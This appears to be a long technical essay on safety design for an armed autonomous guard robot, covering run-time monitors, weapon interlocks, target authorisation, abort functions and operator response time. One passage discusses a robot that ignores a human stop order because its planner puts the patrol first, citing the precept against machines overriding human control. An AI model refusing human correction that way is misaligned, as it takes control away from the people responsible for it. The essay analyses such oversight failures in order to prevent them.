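As the robot approaches the truck, a monitor that works as a simple switch does nothing at 7.6 metres and brakes fully at 7.5. A control barrier function lets the system intervene gradually.

The engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, a 2021 work, uses a model of motion that suits this purpose. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The safety filter then permits only commands that satisfy the inequality

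∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The machine may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets near, and at the edge h may not fall any further. The filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the complex function's command.

For the robot, let d be the distance to the truck, v the speed and u the acceleration. Ignoring the delay for now, the robot can stop in time if h = d − v²/5 is at least zero. With α(h) equal to h, measured per second, the inequality simplifies to

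u ≤ 2.5 × (h/v − 1)

If the robot is still moving at 5 m/s, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the truck | h | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 m | +5 m/s², probably more than the robot can manage |
| 10 m | 5 m | 0, so it may not speed up |
| 7.5 m | 2.5 m | −1.25 m/s², or half braking |
| 5 m | 0 m | −2.5 m/s², or full braking |

The engineers would still have to allow for the half-second delay, which adds a margin of at least 2.5 metres at this speed. Filters of this kind intervene more smoothly than a switch, but according to Hobbs and colleagues they are more complex and generally need more computing power. For a robot that only has to avoid parked trucks, the switch may be good enough.

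### The record in the air

The best-documented use of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in autumn 2014 and protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

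In ASTM's terms, the pilot was the complex function here. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a digital terrain map, and takes control if that path is about to meet the ground. It doesn't diagnose why the pilot is flying towards the ground. The manoeuvre is always the same roll and pull, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

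The collision avoidance system's design requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their choices, the designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where recovery becomes impossible. An activation after that limit doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

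The depot robot could run on a more cautious setting, since an unnecessary stop on an empty track delays it by only a few seconds. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison with lift doors, where a false alarm matters much less than the doors closing on someone.

The 2016 recovery is strong evidence that the architecture can work in service when the supervised controller fails in a way nobody can prevent, but it is weaker evidence about learned controllers. A program that learns by trial and error might search for unusual manoeuvres that the monitor's designers never considered, which a pilot who has passed out doesn't do. Hobbs and colleagues mention that the system's 98% reliability increased test pilots' trust. If that means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, the figure is excellent for a last resort behind a trained pilot but would be poor for a robot that relied on its monitor every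 day.

Run-time assurance has spread well beyond the F-16. Hobbs and colleagues list applications including lane keeping, walking robots, spacecraft and the Robotarium, a test facility where people can run swarms of robots remotely. They consider run-time assurance the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. Nearly all of these examples, though, concern collisions, loss of balance or loss of control, which engineers can describe with positions, speeds and forces.

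### Keeping the monitor separate

A monitor can't reliably protect against software that is able to disable it. Under DSP-9, designers should appropriately partition safety-significant software, physically and functionally. In one of the Department's examples, a ground vehicle's stability checks run in separate software from its autonomous navigation, on a different processor.

Suppose the depot robot's braking monitor shares a processor with the classifier. When 50 visitors arrive by coach, the classifier tries to label them all at once, and the monitor cannot run for two seconds. The monitor's code is still correct, but at 5 m/s the robot travels another 10 metres before braking. Sha's conditions for a safe design cover this case. The complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time and keep working despite every fault the designers assumed.

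Partitioning also makes the system easier to change. If the monitor protects the robot regardless of what the steering network does, engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. This is one of the main attractions of run-time assurance, but it can tempt engineers to neglect the network. ASTM advises designers against using the method to make up for a poor complex function. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see it as a way to add confidence, and think designers still need some confidence in the main controller. A robot whose steering network triggered the brakes every 20 metres might never hit anything, but it would be useless as a guard, and every intervention would be another chance for the brakes to fail.

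### Learning in the field

A robot that keeps learning after its engineers have tested it may start to behave in ways they did not test. Under DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The robot can record what it has learned, and engineers can then analyse and test it as rigorously as the function requires. For example, if the depot's classifier collects a month of night-time pictures and derives better settings from them, it must keep using the old settings while the engineers check the new ones.

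OSP-11 recommends that the operator be able to disable learning mode. With learning off, the robot may still gather data and even develop new decision rules, but it may not act on them. The design must therefore let engineers isolate learning from the behaviour they have already validated, and the robot must keep a copy of the validated version. If the robot has been learning for an hour when the operator disables the mode, it should return to the validated rules, because otherwise it would keep acting on an hour of unchecked changes.

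The guide allows exceptions to this ban. Section 2.2.2 first repeats that a system must not be able to implement changes in behaviour until they have been validated. A few paragraphs later, it allows the machine to learn during a mission and use the new rules. Whether to permit this depends on how the value of the changed behaviour to the mission compares with the risks, including safety risks, of using "non-validated decision logic".

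Confining learning to functions that have nothing to do with safety would only partly reconcile the passages. DSP-13 protects only "safety functionality", and section 2.2.2 notes that learning could be limited to specific tasks. The robot might, for example, learn which route uses the least battery. But if learning affected only harmless functions, there would be no safety risk to weigh. It is also hard to know in advance which functions are harmless. Centring people in the camera picture might have seemed harmless, but it also aimed the gun at them.

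For an armed robot, the stricter rule is better. The exception has some merit for a machine that cannot wait, such as an underwater vehicle that must learn to compensate for a damaged fin to get home. The guide mentions validating new behaviour in real time as a possible technique, but doesn't explain how a machine would do it or who would weigh the mission against the risk. The depot robot returns to its shed every day, so its engineers can validate changes there.

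The Department suggested that keeping learned behaviour within known safe limits should make it easier to validate and let the machine learn more while in use. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, use run-time assurance in a similar way and call it a shield. The depot robot could try different speeds and lines through a bend while the monitor kept it from getting too close to the fence. This works for driving because the monitor can measure how close the robot is to a bad result before it happens.

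### Rejecting uncertain answers

The Department recommends confidence boundaries for learned functions whose results are harder to measure. The system rejects any prediction outside these boundaries and passes the decision to a person. For example, the robot could reject any label that its classifier scores below 0.90, so it would accept "armed intruder" for a picture that scores 0.97 but not for one that scores 0.61.

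Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 people and gets ten wrong. Seven of the wrong labels score below 0.90, and so do 100 correct ones. The operator judges those 107 pictures, and the other three wrong labels get through. This improvement depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong.

Software behaviour that nobody fully anticipated is often not kept safe. Confidence boundaries may not prevent all the unwanted outcomes the Department hoped they could, such as those caused by human bias in developing the software. A classifier that learned to associate dark clothes with weapons, for example, may be very confident that a repairman in black overalls is armed. The boundary would catch errors caused by blurred pictures much more reliably than errors about clearly pictured people whom the training data misrepresent.

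### What a monitor can't check

A simple monitor can detect when a robot is too fast or too close, but it cannot determine whether a person is a combatant. That judgement depends on what the person is carrying, what they are doing and perhaps whether they are trying to surrender. Software able to assess all this would be about as complex as the classifier it was supposed to check.

Simplex avoids a similar difficulty in driving by checking whether the machine can still recover after a command. This check doesn't help with a gun, because a shot can't be undone. The monitor would have to verify that the command was correct before allowing it, without a quick test like the one in the sorting example. The obvious backup is to hold fire, which is usually the safer error at a depot fence but may leave a guard undefended during an attack.

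Defenders of run-time assurance can reply that a monitor is useful even if it can't judge whether a target is legitimate. It can check measurable conditions, such as where the gun is pointing, how old the target picture is and whether the operator's authorisation has expired. These checks would prevent some wrongful shootings, but they wouldn't protect a repairman standing in a permitted firing zone if the picture was recent and the authorisation valid. The Department relies on a human checkpoint to judge whether the target is legitimate.

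Monitors also depend on sensors, which they often share with the software they check. If fog makes the rangefinder report 20 metres when the truck is 6 metres away, neither the steering network nor the monitor will detect that the truck is too close. ASTM addresses this with an input manager, which discards impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares independent measurements using a model of how they should change together. If the wheels report 5 m/s and the range to a parked truck hasn't changed for a second, one of the two must be wrong. Engineers can also give the monitor a different type of sensor. Both measures can still fail, because mud might coat two sensors at once and a slow drift can look plausible at every step.

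Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on is known to have failed. That is sensible when a pilot is flying, because a system with a faulty navigation unit might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. On a robot with nobody aboard, a monitor that stops intervening leaves only the complex software in control. The depot's designers would need a different response, such as stopping the robot while its brakes still worked and the last reliable data were still usable.

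Even a correct decision to switch can cause trouble. Full braking may be safe on a level track but tip the robot over on a bank. The system can also chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. The backup slows the robot, the monitor detects no danger, the network speeds up again, and the cycle repeats until a part wears out. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch and advises them to prevent chattering. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until the robot meets a separate condition for release, such as a complete stop. Auto GCAS has a temporary latch that keeps it in control until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and interlocks that block its manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling.

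These remedies work better against accidental switching than against an adversary. An intruder who knows how the monitor works could make the robot brake whenever he liked by throwing a rucksack in front of it. With a latch that only the operator can release, the robot would then stay stopped until the operator responded.

The mathematical guarantees are conditional in a similar way. Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the main controller does, but that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real system departs significantly from the model. For example, an engineer can prove that the robot stops within 7.5 metres if its brakes slow it by 2.5 m/s every second, but the proof does not apply if worn tracks weaken the braking.

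The great strength of the method is that engineers don't have to foresee what the complex software will do. They do have to choose what to monitor, so they must foresee which states are dangerous. If nobody has listed aiming at passers-by as a hazard, a robot can do it while staying within every limit on time, space and speed.

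## How is a weapon kept from firing by mistake or at the wrong target?

A shot can't be undone, so engineers have to prevent mistaken ones. Three of the five example mishaps in the 2021 guide concern weapons, and each needs a different defence.

| Mishap | At the depot | Main defence | Precepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun fires although nobody commanded it | Water in a connector fires the gun in the shed | Keep power away from the gun | OSP-4, DSP-4, DSP-10 |
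| The shot hits the system itself or a friendly one | A burst aimed at an intruder hits a second robot | Limit where the gun can point and fire | DSP-5 |
| A person or program deliberately fires at the wrong target | The operator shoots a repairman labelled "armed intruder" | Control who chooses targets, and for how long the choice is valid | OSP-8, DSP-6, DSP-14 |

The wording of the precepts reflects how hard it is to prevent the third mishap, firing on a friendly or unintended target. Designers should "prevent" the first two mishaps under DSP-4 and DSP-5, but only "minimize the potential" for the third under DSP-6.

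### A shot that nobody commanded

Ordnance engineers worked on preventing accidental firing long before anyone armed a robot. Much of their experience comes from fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, explained that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that their warheads were prone to go off unintentionally. Fuzes of the Second World War had to sense two independent physical conditions before arming. An artillery shell's fuze, for example, can require both the shock of firing and the spin of flight, so that a fall from a lorry, which jolts the shell without spinning it, doesn't arm it.

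The simplest precaution is to leave a gun unloaded and without power. Under OSP-4, the crew loads and powers up weapons as late as possible. The Department of Defense described this in 2021 as standard procedure for manned systems, yet the 2007 guide had found it in neither department-wide nor service policy.

Suppose the robot patrols for 8,000 hours a year and has 20 alerts of ten minutes each. If the operator turns on the gun's firing power only during alerts, the gun is live for 3 hours and 20 minutes a year instead of 8,000 hours. A short circuit that appears and clears between alerts cannot fire the gun because the firing circuit has no power. But a short circuit that is still there at the next alert will fire the gun as soon as the operator turns on the power, perhaps with a repairman in front of it. A person or an automatic system must therefore test the firing circuit before the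 operator turns on the power.

Late arming also delays the weapon's response. In 2007 the Department noted that some users would want their weapons ready for combat as soon as possible. If the depot's gun takes 15 seconds to load and energise, a guard under fire has to wait that long for help.

DSP-4 covers how the operator's commands reach the gun. The Department of Defense recommends at least two messages, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a separate action. The robot should act on them only if they arrive in the right order and carry the gun's identifier. At the depot, the operator might turn a key to arm the gun and then press a trigger to fire it. If someone bumps the trigger before the key is turned, the robot ignores the fire command. If the depot buys a second robot, the identifier keeps a command meant for one robot from firing the other's gun.

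This two-message rule was a numbered precept in 2007, but it now appears only in the notes to DSP-4 and DSP-10. A manager who reads only the list of 36 precepts will miss it.

DSP-10 is about failures that could defeat several safeguards at once. Its notes call for at least two independent safety features, each able by itself to prevent firing.

### One in a million, and the shared connector

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the US fuze safety standard, sets a numerical target. Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence, the safety system may fail in no more than one fuze in a million. Redington listed the standard's limits for munitions that are launched:

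| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The robot's ordinary bullets contain no fuzes, so these limits don't apply to its gun, but the robot's designers can still use the reasoning behind them. *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) traces that reasoning to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal. According to the minutes, the objective should give a reasonably good chance that nobody would die in firing the entire stockpile of an item. Gladstone noted that this target is far stricter than the risks people accept in daily and military life. He thought this was because soldiers can accept being shot at but won't accept injury from the accidental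 failure of their own weapons.

Two independent features make the target achievable. In 1965, engineers estimated that if each feature failed once in 2,500 times, both would fail together no more than once in five million times (the exact figure is one in 6.25 million). To reach one in a million, each feature can fail as often as once in 1,000 times, which engineers can check with a few thousand tests instead of a few million.

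The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the robot's two safety features each fail once in 1,000 times, but their wires run through the same connector. If water in that connector causes one in 100 of each feature's failures and always disables both, the result changes a great deal:

| Design | Chance that every feature has failed |
|---|---|
| Two independent features | 1 in 1,000,000 |
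| Two features, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Two features, 10% of failures shared | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three features, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 100,000 |

A third feature hardly helps, because the water disables that one too. The team would do better to separate the wiring.

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) distinguished this kind of common-cause failure from a common-mode failure, in which components fail in the same way, whether or not the cause is the same. For example, two relays might both stick closed and leave the gun live. For some electronic fuzes, the planned edition of the standard required at least three switches in the energy path, at least one of them dynamic. A dynamic switch passes energy only while something keeps turning it on and off, so it blocks the energy if it sticks in either position.

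Shared causes of failure can be hard to foresee. Redington recalled certified components that failed because of the "pass" mark somebody had put on them. If both of the robot's safety features went through that inspection, it could disable them both.

Fuze engineers make more pessimistic assumptions about software than about hardware. MIL-STD-882E doesn't assign software a failure probability, but Redington reported that the Army fuze safety board's guidance sets it at around 100% for software and microprocessor logic. Engineers can then leave the software's inner workings out of the fault tree, provided that the hardware behind it meets the target alone. For the depot robot in its shed, the calculation would be 1 (for the software) × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The team doesn't need to understand the neural network, because it can assume that the software will command a shot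 at the worst possible moment.

This works only if the software can't operate the safety features. Under the rules Janow described, any software that designers couldn't isolate from those features would count as part of the fuzing system and have to meet the standard. A similar rule at the depot would give designers a strong reason to isolate the classifier from the interlocks.

### Where the gun may point

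The crew at Lohatla were already firing, so a safeguard against uncommanded shots might not have stopped the burst. Under DSP-5, designers define zones where a weapon may not point or fire. They can enforce a zone with a hard stop, which physically blocks the gun, or a soft stop in the control system.

A steel stop works well for the robot's own camera mast, which is always in the same place relative to the gun. The depot's buildings are harder to protect. If the robot always drives round the fence in the same direction, a stop on one side keeps the gun from pointing at them. If it turns back, the buildings are on its other side, and the stop keeps the gun from pointing at the fence instead. The engineers would then need a zone that software recalculates from the robot's position and heading, which can fail in more ways than a steel stop.

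The size of the no-fire zone around a moving friend depends on how old its last position report is. Suppose a second robot is 100 metres from the gun, crossing the line of fire at 3 m/s, and its last report is 2 seconds old. It could be 6 metres from the reported position. With another 5 metres for its size and for navigation errors, the zone must extend 11 metres to each side, or about 6 degrees. If the report is 10 seconds old, the zone must extend 35 metres to each side, or about 19 degrees. If reports stop, the zone keeps growing until the gun can't fire anywhere along the fence.

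Munitions in flight need zones too. In one of the Department's examples, a defensive weapon fires immediately after an offensive one is launched, and the two collide. Designers have to consider the timing of each launch as well as its direction.

In another example, a system uses the wrong no-fire area and shoots itself. The notes to DSP-10 recommend storing safety data in more than one part of memory and comparing the copies before use. This catches a corrupted copy, but if a mechanic fits a taller camera mast and nobody updates the no-fire area, the copies will still match even though they are all wrong.

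DSP-5 protects friendly unmanned systems and weapons, and DSP-6 protects friendly people. A no-fire zone can also protect people if the system has their location. The depot's repair register creates such a zone around each scheduled job, but not around a repairman who stops to fix something he has just noticed.

### Who may choose the target

Under OSP-8, either a human can authorise a shot, or the control entity, which may be software, can authorise it under criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. These criteria can include a location, a time, an event or a successful change of state. The Department of Defense prefers that a human control the decision, although one of its examples treats launching the system as authorisation to fire.

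Under DSP-14, a system should autonomously select and engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. An algorithm may recommend people as targets, but the operator must make the final decision. Senior officials must review any exceptions.

Predefining a target protects bystanders only if the description excludes them. An officer who authorises fire at "anyone who cuts the wire" has an attacker in mind, but the authorisation would also permit the weapon to fire at a repairman who cuts the wire to replace a damaged section.

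Authorisations also go out of date. The Department wants confirmed targets to have an expiry time that suits the mission, but gives no figure. At the depot, the operator might confirm an attacker at a gap in the fence just before the radio link fails. A repairman walking towards the gap from 20 metres away at 1.5 m/s would reach it in about 13 seconds. A 30-second authorisation would therefore be too long unless the robot could reliably tell the two men apart.

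The notes to DSP-14 treat a lost link and a detected fault differently:

| Event | What the robot may still engage |
|---|---|
| Unexpected communications problem | Only targets a human has already selected, until the authorisation expires |
| Critical system fault | Nothing by itself; it goes to a fail-safe response |
| Detected fault in target classification | Nothing by itself, including preset target groups; it alerts the operator |

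The stricter treatment of faults makes sense because a robot that loses its link may still recognise the confirmed attacker, whereas one with a faulty classifier may not. But the last row covers only faults that the system detects, and a classifier that mistakes a wrench for a rifle may pass all its self-tests.

The rule on lost links came from the 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a binding policy that required it for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The same paragraph allowed human-supervised weapons to choose targets other than people when defending staffed installations against very fast or overwhelming attacks. A supervised depot robot could therefore have fired on a swarm of incoming drones, but not on an intruder. The 2021 guide cites that paragraph by number, but the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 directive,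 so programmes have to find the matching provisions in the new text.

DSP-6 adds a check by a second person. In the Department's example, the control entity asks to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognises them and refuses. The check works if the second person has different information. An officer who sees only the picture labelled "armed intruder" is likely to repeat the operator's mistake, as the Patriot crews did with the US Navy jet. The label is then a common cause of both mistakes, like water in the shared connector.

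Other examples under DSP-6 have little to do with choosing a target. They include disabling fire-control messages during training and switching off the response to tampering during maintenance. These measures help prevent an uncommanded shot, but a programme could cite them as evidence that it had followed DSP-6 without making the repairman at the fence any safer.

### When every interlock works

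Suppose the operator believes the label, turns the key and presses the trigger. The two messages arrive in the right order with the right identifier. The gun is pointing away from the buildings and the camera mast, so the safety features allow it to fire. It kills the repairman even though every safeguard against the first two mishaps has worked correctly.

In the shed, both safety features have to fail before the software can fire the gun. At the fence, the operator has deliberately released them, so each factor of 1/1,000 becomes 1. What remains is the chance of choosing the wrong target, which the earlier fault tree put at one wrongful shooting for about every 1,100 repairmen. If the team made each safety feature ten times as reliable, the figure for the shed would improve from one in a million to one in 100 million. The figure for the fence would still be one in 1,100. (Measuring that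 error rate is a difficult testing problem of its own.)

Redington described the fault trees that review boards use for fuzes as "not concerned with functioning as intended". That limit makes sense for a fuze, but a fault tree with the same limit would leave out the repairman's death, because the gun did what the operator commanded.

A fuze can detect launch by sensing conditions, such as acceleration and spin, that almost never occur together in storage or transport. An armed robot has no comparable signal to distinguish a lawful shot from a wrongful one. Its position, speed and gun angle may be the same whether the person it is aiming at holds a rifle or a wrench.

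Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes the current directive's list of possible causes of failure. Interlocks can contain many of the listed malfunctions and coding errors, but they are much weaker against human error, spoofing and decoys, which can lead an operator to send a valid command in error.

If the gun has no power while the robot drives back to its shed, a false alarm on the way can't make it fire. The separate arming step also gives the operator a few seconds to look again, but this helps only if the operator uses the time and the picture shows enough to reveal the mistake.

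### Can software consent to firing?

Under DSP-4, weapon-release systems "cannot be controlled by AI functionality", while OSP-8 allows software to consent to firing if it follows preset criteria. Whether the two conflict depends on what "controlled" and "AI" mean.

In one test case, the operator sets three criteria for firing: the time is between 22:00 and 05:00, the target is inside a marked strip, and the classifier has labelled it "hostile drone". A short, verified program allows the weapon to fire only if all three are met.

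One way to reconcile the provisions is to distinguish AI from other software. OSP-8 might allow only ordinary code to consent, since such code can check a clock or a position. The short program would qualify, except that one of its three criteria comes from a neural network. The guide's glossary also defines AI very broadly, as software with traits such as recognising patterns, planning or solving problems. Under the notes to OSP-8, the operator is expected to set starting conditions for "any AI or autonomous behavior", which suggests that the drafters didn't mean to exclude AI from the engagement.

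Another reading limits the ban to hardware. DSP-4 lists items such as ignition circuits, bomb racks and lasers, so AI might be allowed to request a shot as long as a separate, conventional circuit fires it. Under this reading, the test case would pass. But if the circuit fires whenever the time and place are right and the classifier labels the target a hostile drone, separating it from the AI does not correct a wrong label.

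On the narrowest reading, AI is only barred from bypassing the safety features, so it could still fire a gun that a person had armed. The notes to DSP-4 support this reading, since they say that AI should not be able to subvert the features that control arming. But an example under OSP-6 is stricter and says that the functions for engaging and firing "should not be AI controlled".

The two-message rule may be more effective than the ban. According to the notes, "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform". This could mean that neither message may come from the robot, or that at least one must come from elsewhere. On either reading, software aboard the robot can't both arm and fire the gun. The operator might arm it with the key and leave the firing decision to the program. If the program ran in the control station, it could send both messages, and one wrong label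 could trigger both.

A cautious programme would apply DSP-4 to any design in which a wrong output from the AI is enough to make the weapon fire when it should hold fire. The test case fails that standard, because the clock and the marked strip can't correct a wrong label. The guide doesn't make clear whether the drafters intended DSP-4 to apply this way.

The uncertainty matters less for human targets, because DSP-14 leaves the final decision to the operator unless senior officials have approved something else. It matters more for drones and other objects that may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. OSP-8 appears to let software fire at them, while DSP-4 appears to forbid this if the software needs AI to recognise them. A programme's engineers would have to establish whether their design deviates from DSP-4 before the programme could ask for approval to deviate.

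## Can a person step in, and what should the machine do when nobody can?

After the interlocks have released the gun, or the robot has turned towards the car park, someone may still have a few seconds to stop it. That person needs authority over the machine, a working link, and enough time to notice what is going wrong. If any of these is missing, the robot has to reach a reasonably safe condition by itself.

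### Authority over the machine

Under PSP-5, an unmanned system should never override human control or refuse a person's request to regain it. The Department of Defense allows no exception, because a machine's goals may drift from those of the people who sent it out. The department considers it "completely unknown" whether designers can rule this out in a fully autonomous system, so each programme must make sure that a person can take back control if it happens.

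OSP-9 and OSP-10, which cover taking control and aborting a mission, apply only where "appropriate and feasible". They are consistent with PSP-5 if engineers distinguish a machine that can't receive an order from one that receives it and ignores it. A depot robot has subverted human command if it receives an order to stop but keeps driving because its planner gives the patrol a higher priority.

A command that the robot blocks for safety is harder to classify. Suppose the operator orders the robot forward, and its braking monitor stops it short of a repairman the operator hasn't seen. PSP-5, read literally, prohibits that stop. But under DSP-2 and DSP-7, the system should reject commands that break its predefined rules or don't suit its current state, so the drafters can't have meant that every command must succeed. A sensible programme would allow limits that people set in advance and engineers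 can verify, but not refusals that the software generates on its own.

Letting people make the final decision works best when they have better information than the machine, as the operator does in one of the guide's examples for PSP-5. That isn't always the case. The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down overrode the automatic abort, and the aircraft crashed. An operator who can release a safety limit needs to know why the limit is there.

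### Taking control and aborting

An operator can take control and drive the robot, or abort, which only tells it to stop what it is doing and go to a safe state. Aborting requires less skill and usually less time. The Department of Defense recommends manual control when someone has tampered with the system, or when damage or a fault has degraded it. To take over safely, the operator has to know where the camera is pointing, how fast the robot is moving and what is behind the robot. If a person is in danger, aborting is usually the better first response.

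Under OSP-10, the abort function should be separate from manual control and from the AI software, and it may need its own command pathway. At the depot, that pathway could be a second radio receiver wired directly to the brakes and the gun's power supply. The receiver would still work if the classifier froze the main processor.

The text of DSP-8, the matching design precept, does not include the phrase "appropriate and feasible", although its explanatory notes include "if possible". Every unmanned system should have an abort function, even if an operator can't always reach it. The machine can trigger the function itself when it detects tampering or an internal fault, so the function is useful even on an underwater robot out of radio contact.

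Designers have to decide exactly what an abort stops. An abort that stops only the route planner may leave the gun live, and one that cuts all power may release the brakes on a slope. The Department of Defense wants programmes to list the functions that an abort covers and to test each transition. It also wants an abort for each machine in a group, in case one of them doesn't act on a command sent to all.

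The guide describes the abort function as a "back door" past the AI, which an intruder might also use. Under PSP-8, the programme office should secure the link between the machine and its controller. In one of the examples, someone takes over an unmanned boat and steers it into its host ship. Designers can limit the damage by restricting the abort channel to aborting. An intruder who faked an abort would then leave a stretch of fence unguarded, but could not use that channel to take control of the machine gun.

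### A time budget for the operator

The Department of Defense considers adequate response time essential to human command but gives no figures, so the budget below uses assumed times. The depot robot has left its route and is heading at 5 m/s towards a mechanic 40 metres away.

| Step | Operator watching this robot | Operator looking at another screen |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the console | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
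| The operator notices | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |
| The operator decides to abort | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| The operator works the abort switch | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| The command arrives and the brakes respond | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total delay | 5.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 25 m | 40 m |
| Distance covered before stopping | 30 m | 45 m |

The attentive operator stops the robot 10 metres short of the mechanic, but when the operator is distracted, the robot hits the mechanic at full speed just as the brakes begin to work. The automatic braking monitor described earlier needed only 7.5 metres to stop the robot, so a person is a poor substitute for it in a case like this.

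In this time budget, an alarm that brought the distracted operator's eyes back to the right screen could save three seconds, while even a perfect radio link would save less than one.

DSP-15, which covers common controls, includes the example of an abort switch that requires two actions in a fixed order, so that nobody triggers it by accident. If the second action takes 0.4 seconds, the robot travels another 2 metres. That delay is acceptable as long as the switch is in the same place on every console, as the precept's notes recommend, because an operator who has to search for it will lose much more time.

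A 20-second countdown to firing may be too short, even though an attentive operator can cancel within five seconds. The operator may first have to decide whether a man at the fence is holding a wrench or a rifle, and might want to call the maintenance office. If that check takes 25 seconds, the operator must either cancel every doubtful shot or let some go ahead unchecked. The team should therefore time the checks operators make before it chooses the length of the countdown.

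### Watching a machine that is usually right

The time an operator takes to notice a problem is probably the least certain entry in the budget. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* blames part of the difficulty on "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate every function they can and leave people to monitor the system and override it when its logic is wrong. Research and experience suggest that people do this job badly. The article also attributes the Patriot crews' mistakes in 2003 partly to automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People with this bias monitor less carefully and accept the machine's answers too readily.

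After Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance. Breaking Defense (2017) reported his conclusion that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto" fully automated. He also described a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation.

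The depot's classifier would be in that middle ground. The operator would check every label if it mislabelled one person in three, and wouldn't need to check any if it never made a mistake. Suppose it labels ten people a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It then makes a mistake about once every 100 days, and an operator who covers one of three daily shifts sees one about every 300 days. Each correct label in between gives that operator more reason to stop checking closely.

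A programme would need both a trained crew and a clear display, because training helps only up to a point. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, argues that no amount of training can make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing.

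The notes to DSP-3 include two useful measures for the display. The system should be able to show its actual status as well as the status the operator commanded. If the operator orders the depot robot to stop and it keeps rolling, a console that shows only the commanded status will display "stopped". The system should also detect when whoever is controlling it starts performing worse. For example, the console might alert an officer if the operator hasn't responded to anything for ten minutes.

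Case studies and long experience show that people miss things, but the depot team can't tell from them whether to allow 1.5 seconds or 15 for an operator to notice a fault. The team could find out by inserting false labels into ordinary night shifts, with the gun disconnected, and timing the operators' responses. A demonstration at ten in the morning, with an operator who expects a fault, would make responses look much faster.

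In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships that sets a demanding standard for operators. According to the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), crews and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, and should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. Designers can provide the time and information, but Patriot's history suggests that they can't guarantee an operator will be prepared after six uneventful hours in front of a screen.

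### One operator, several robots

Supervising several machines adds another delay, because the operator may be busy with one when another needs help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) examines how automation could reduce these waits.

A rough calculation shows how much they could matter at the depot. Suppose one operator supervises four robots. Each robot sends six requests an hour, perhaps about a branch on the track or an unclear label, and each request takes 45 seconds. The operator is busy for only 30% of the hour, which a manager might consider a light workload.

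If one of the robots starts a 20-second countdown to firing, the operator must be free within the first 15 seconds, because cancelling takes five. The other three robots each make six 45-second requests an hour, which together take up 810 seconds, or 22.5% of the operator's time. If the operator finishes each task before starting the next, a countdown that starts during a task will find more than 15 seconds of that task remaining two-thirds of the time. About 15% of all countdowns will therefore run out before the operator can cancel them.

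An alarm that interrupts other work would reduce that figure, and the notes to DSP-3 recommend putting critical tasks first. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive independently, but intruders could easily trigger several together. If they cut the fence in four places at once, the last robot in the queue would wait 135 seconds.

A programme therefore shouldn't treat an extra robot as a minor change. The IMO code gives the example of a remote operations centre with approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval.

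### Changing operators

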